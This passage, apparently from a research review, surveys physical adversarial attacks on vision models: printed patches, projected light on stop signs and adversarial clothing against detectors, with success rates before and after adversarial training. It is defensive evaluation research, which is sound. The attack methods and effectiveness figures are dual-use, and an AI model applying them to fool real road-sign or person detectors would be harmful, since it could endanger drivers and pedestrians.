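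The researchers also attached a printed patch to the back of a real car and filmed it while driving. The original model's depth map had a "hole" where the patch was, but the defended model's did not. They give no error figures for this test and do not say whether they re-optimised the patch for the defended model.

### Re-optimised attacks on real objects

No published test of a classifier or detector has combined a patch-trained model, a patch optimised against that model's weights, and photographs of the patch in a real scene, though some have come close.

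Chiang and colleagues printed a universal patch prepared for rotation, noise and changes in brightness, and tested it against a detector with an extra network in front that masks patches. In the INRIA version, patch training had also changed the detector's own weights, so this comes quite close to a printed test of a patch-trained detector. However, they first checked the patch on the undefended detector and then showed the same patch to the defended one. They report that the defence worked in most cases but give no counts, and they did not show the patch to the detector they had trained without the masking network.

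In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) replaced the printed patch with light projected onto a real stop sign. They filmed the sign under 27 projected colours and trained a small network to predict how any projected colour would look to the camera. The optimiser used this network inside an EOT loop that varied the background, brightness, viewing angle and size of the sign. It therefore accounted for the surface and the camera much more directly than a generic printability score does.

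They then filmed the sign with a phone from different distances and angles, and tested two road-sign classifiers with and without adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the classifier did not recognise the stop sign.

| Light on the sign before projection | Gtsrb-CNN, undefended → trained | Lisa-CNN, undefended → trained |
|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0 → 20.2 | 100.0 → 0.1 |
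| 180 lux | 90.5 → 23.6 | 100.0 → 0.9 |
| 300 lux | 56.5 → 48.2 | 99.8 → 0.0 |
| 440 lux | 56.3 → 40.2 | 98.4 → 0.6 |
| 600 lux | 12.8 → 10.9 | 69.1 → 0.0 |

Training made one classifier almost immune to these projections and helped the other mainly in dim light. The paper reports the trained classifiers' clean accuracy only on standard test images, so some of Gtsrb-CNN's remaining errors may not be due to the projection.

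The training used noise across the whole image and no patches. Lovisotto and colleagues also point out that they tested a defender who adapts to the attack, but not an attacker who adapts to the defence. The projections were made for the undefended classifiers, so they are equivalent to fixed patches.

Only Zhang, Hu and colleagues re-optimised a printed attack against a defended detector and filmed the result. Noise training had cut the success rate of clothes made for the undefended Faster R-CNN by 91 percentage points. With new clothes made for the noise-trained version, the success rate rose by 71 points. They optimised both sets of clothes with EOT and random shifts of the pattern to allow for different body shapes, so EOT cannot account for the difference.

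An attacker may not know which defence is in use. The researchers optimised another set of clothes against three detectors at once, and the results show how much that uncertainty weakens the attack.

| Detector | Clothes made for that detector | One set made for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Noise-trained | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| With FNC | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Average | 90.6% | 86.5% |

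The EOT inequality applies here too, with detectors in place of lighting conditions. The single set averaged only 4 points less than the three tailored ones, and it works whichever of these detectors is running. The 64.8% is also an average over all viewing angles. When the wearer faced the camera, the single set succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence in the study.

These results suggest that patch-trained detectors may also be vulnerable, but the experiments did not test one. The clothes cover far more of a person than a patch does, and the defended detector had trained only on faint noise. Zhang, Hu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no adversarial training method designed for detectors and physical attacks, which may be why they did not include one. Gittings and colleagues had published such a method in 2021, and *PBCAT* appeared in 2025.

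Neither the tests of PBCAT nor the 2026 work by Zhang, Chang and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues included a printed attack made for a patch-trained detector. A newer printed test may exist.

A projector would make a first version of the missing test fairly quick. Lovisotto and colleagues needed less than two minutes to film the colours and less than ten to optimise a projection against YOLOv3 on one graphics processor. Someone with a patch-trained road-sign classifier could project a pattern made for the undefended version, then one made for the defended version, without moving the sign or the camera. This would show whether a re-optimised attack survives real light, distance and a real lens, though it would not include a printer's colour errors.
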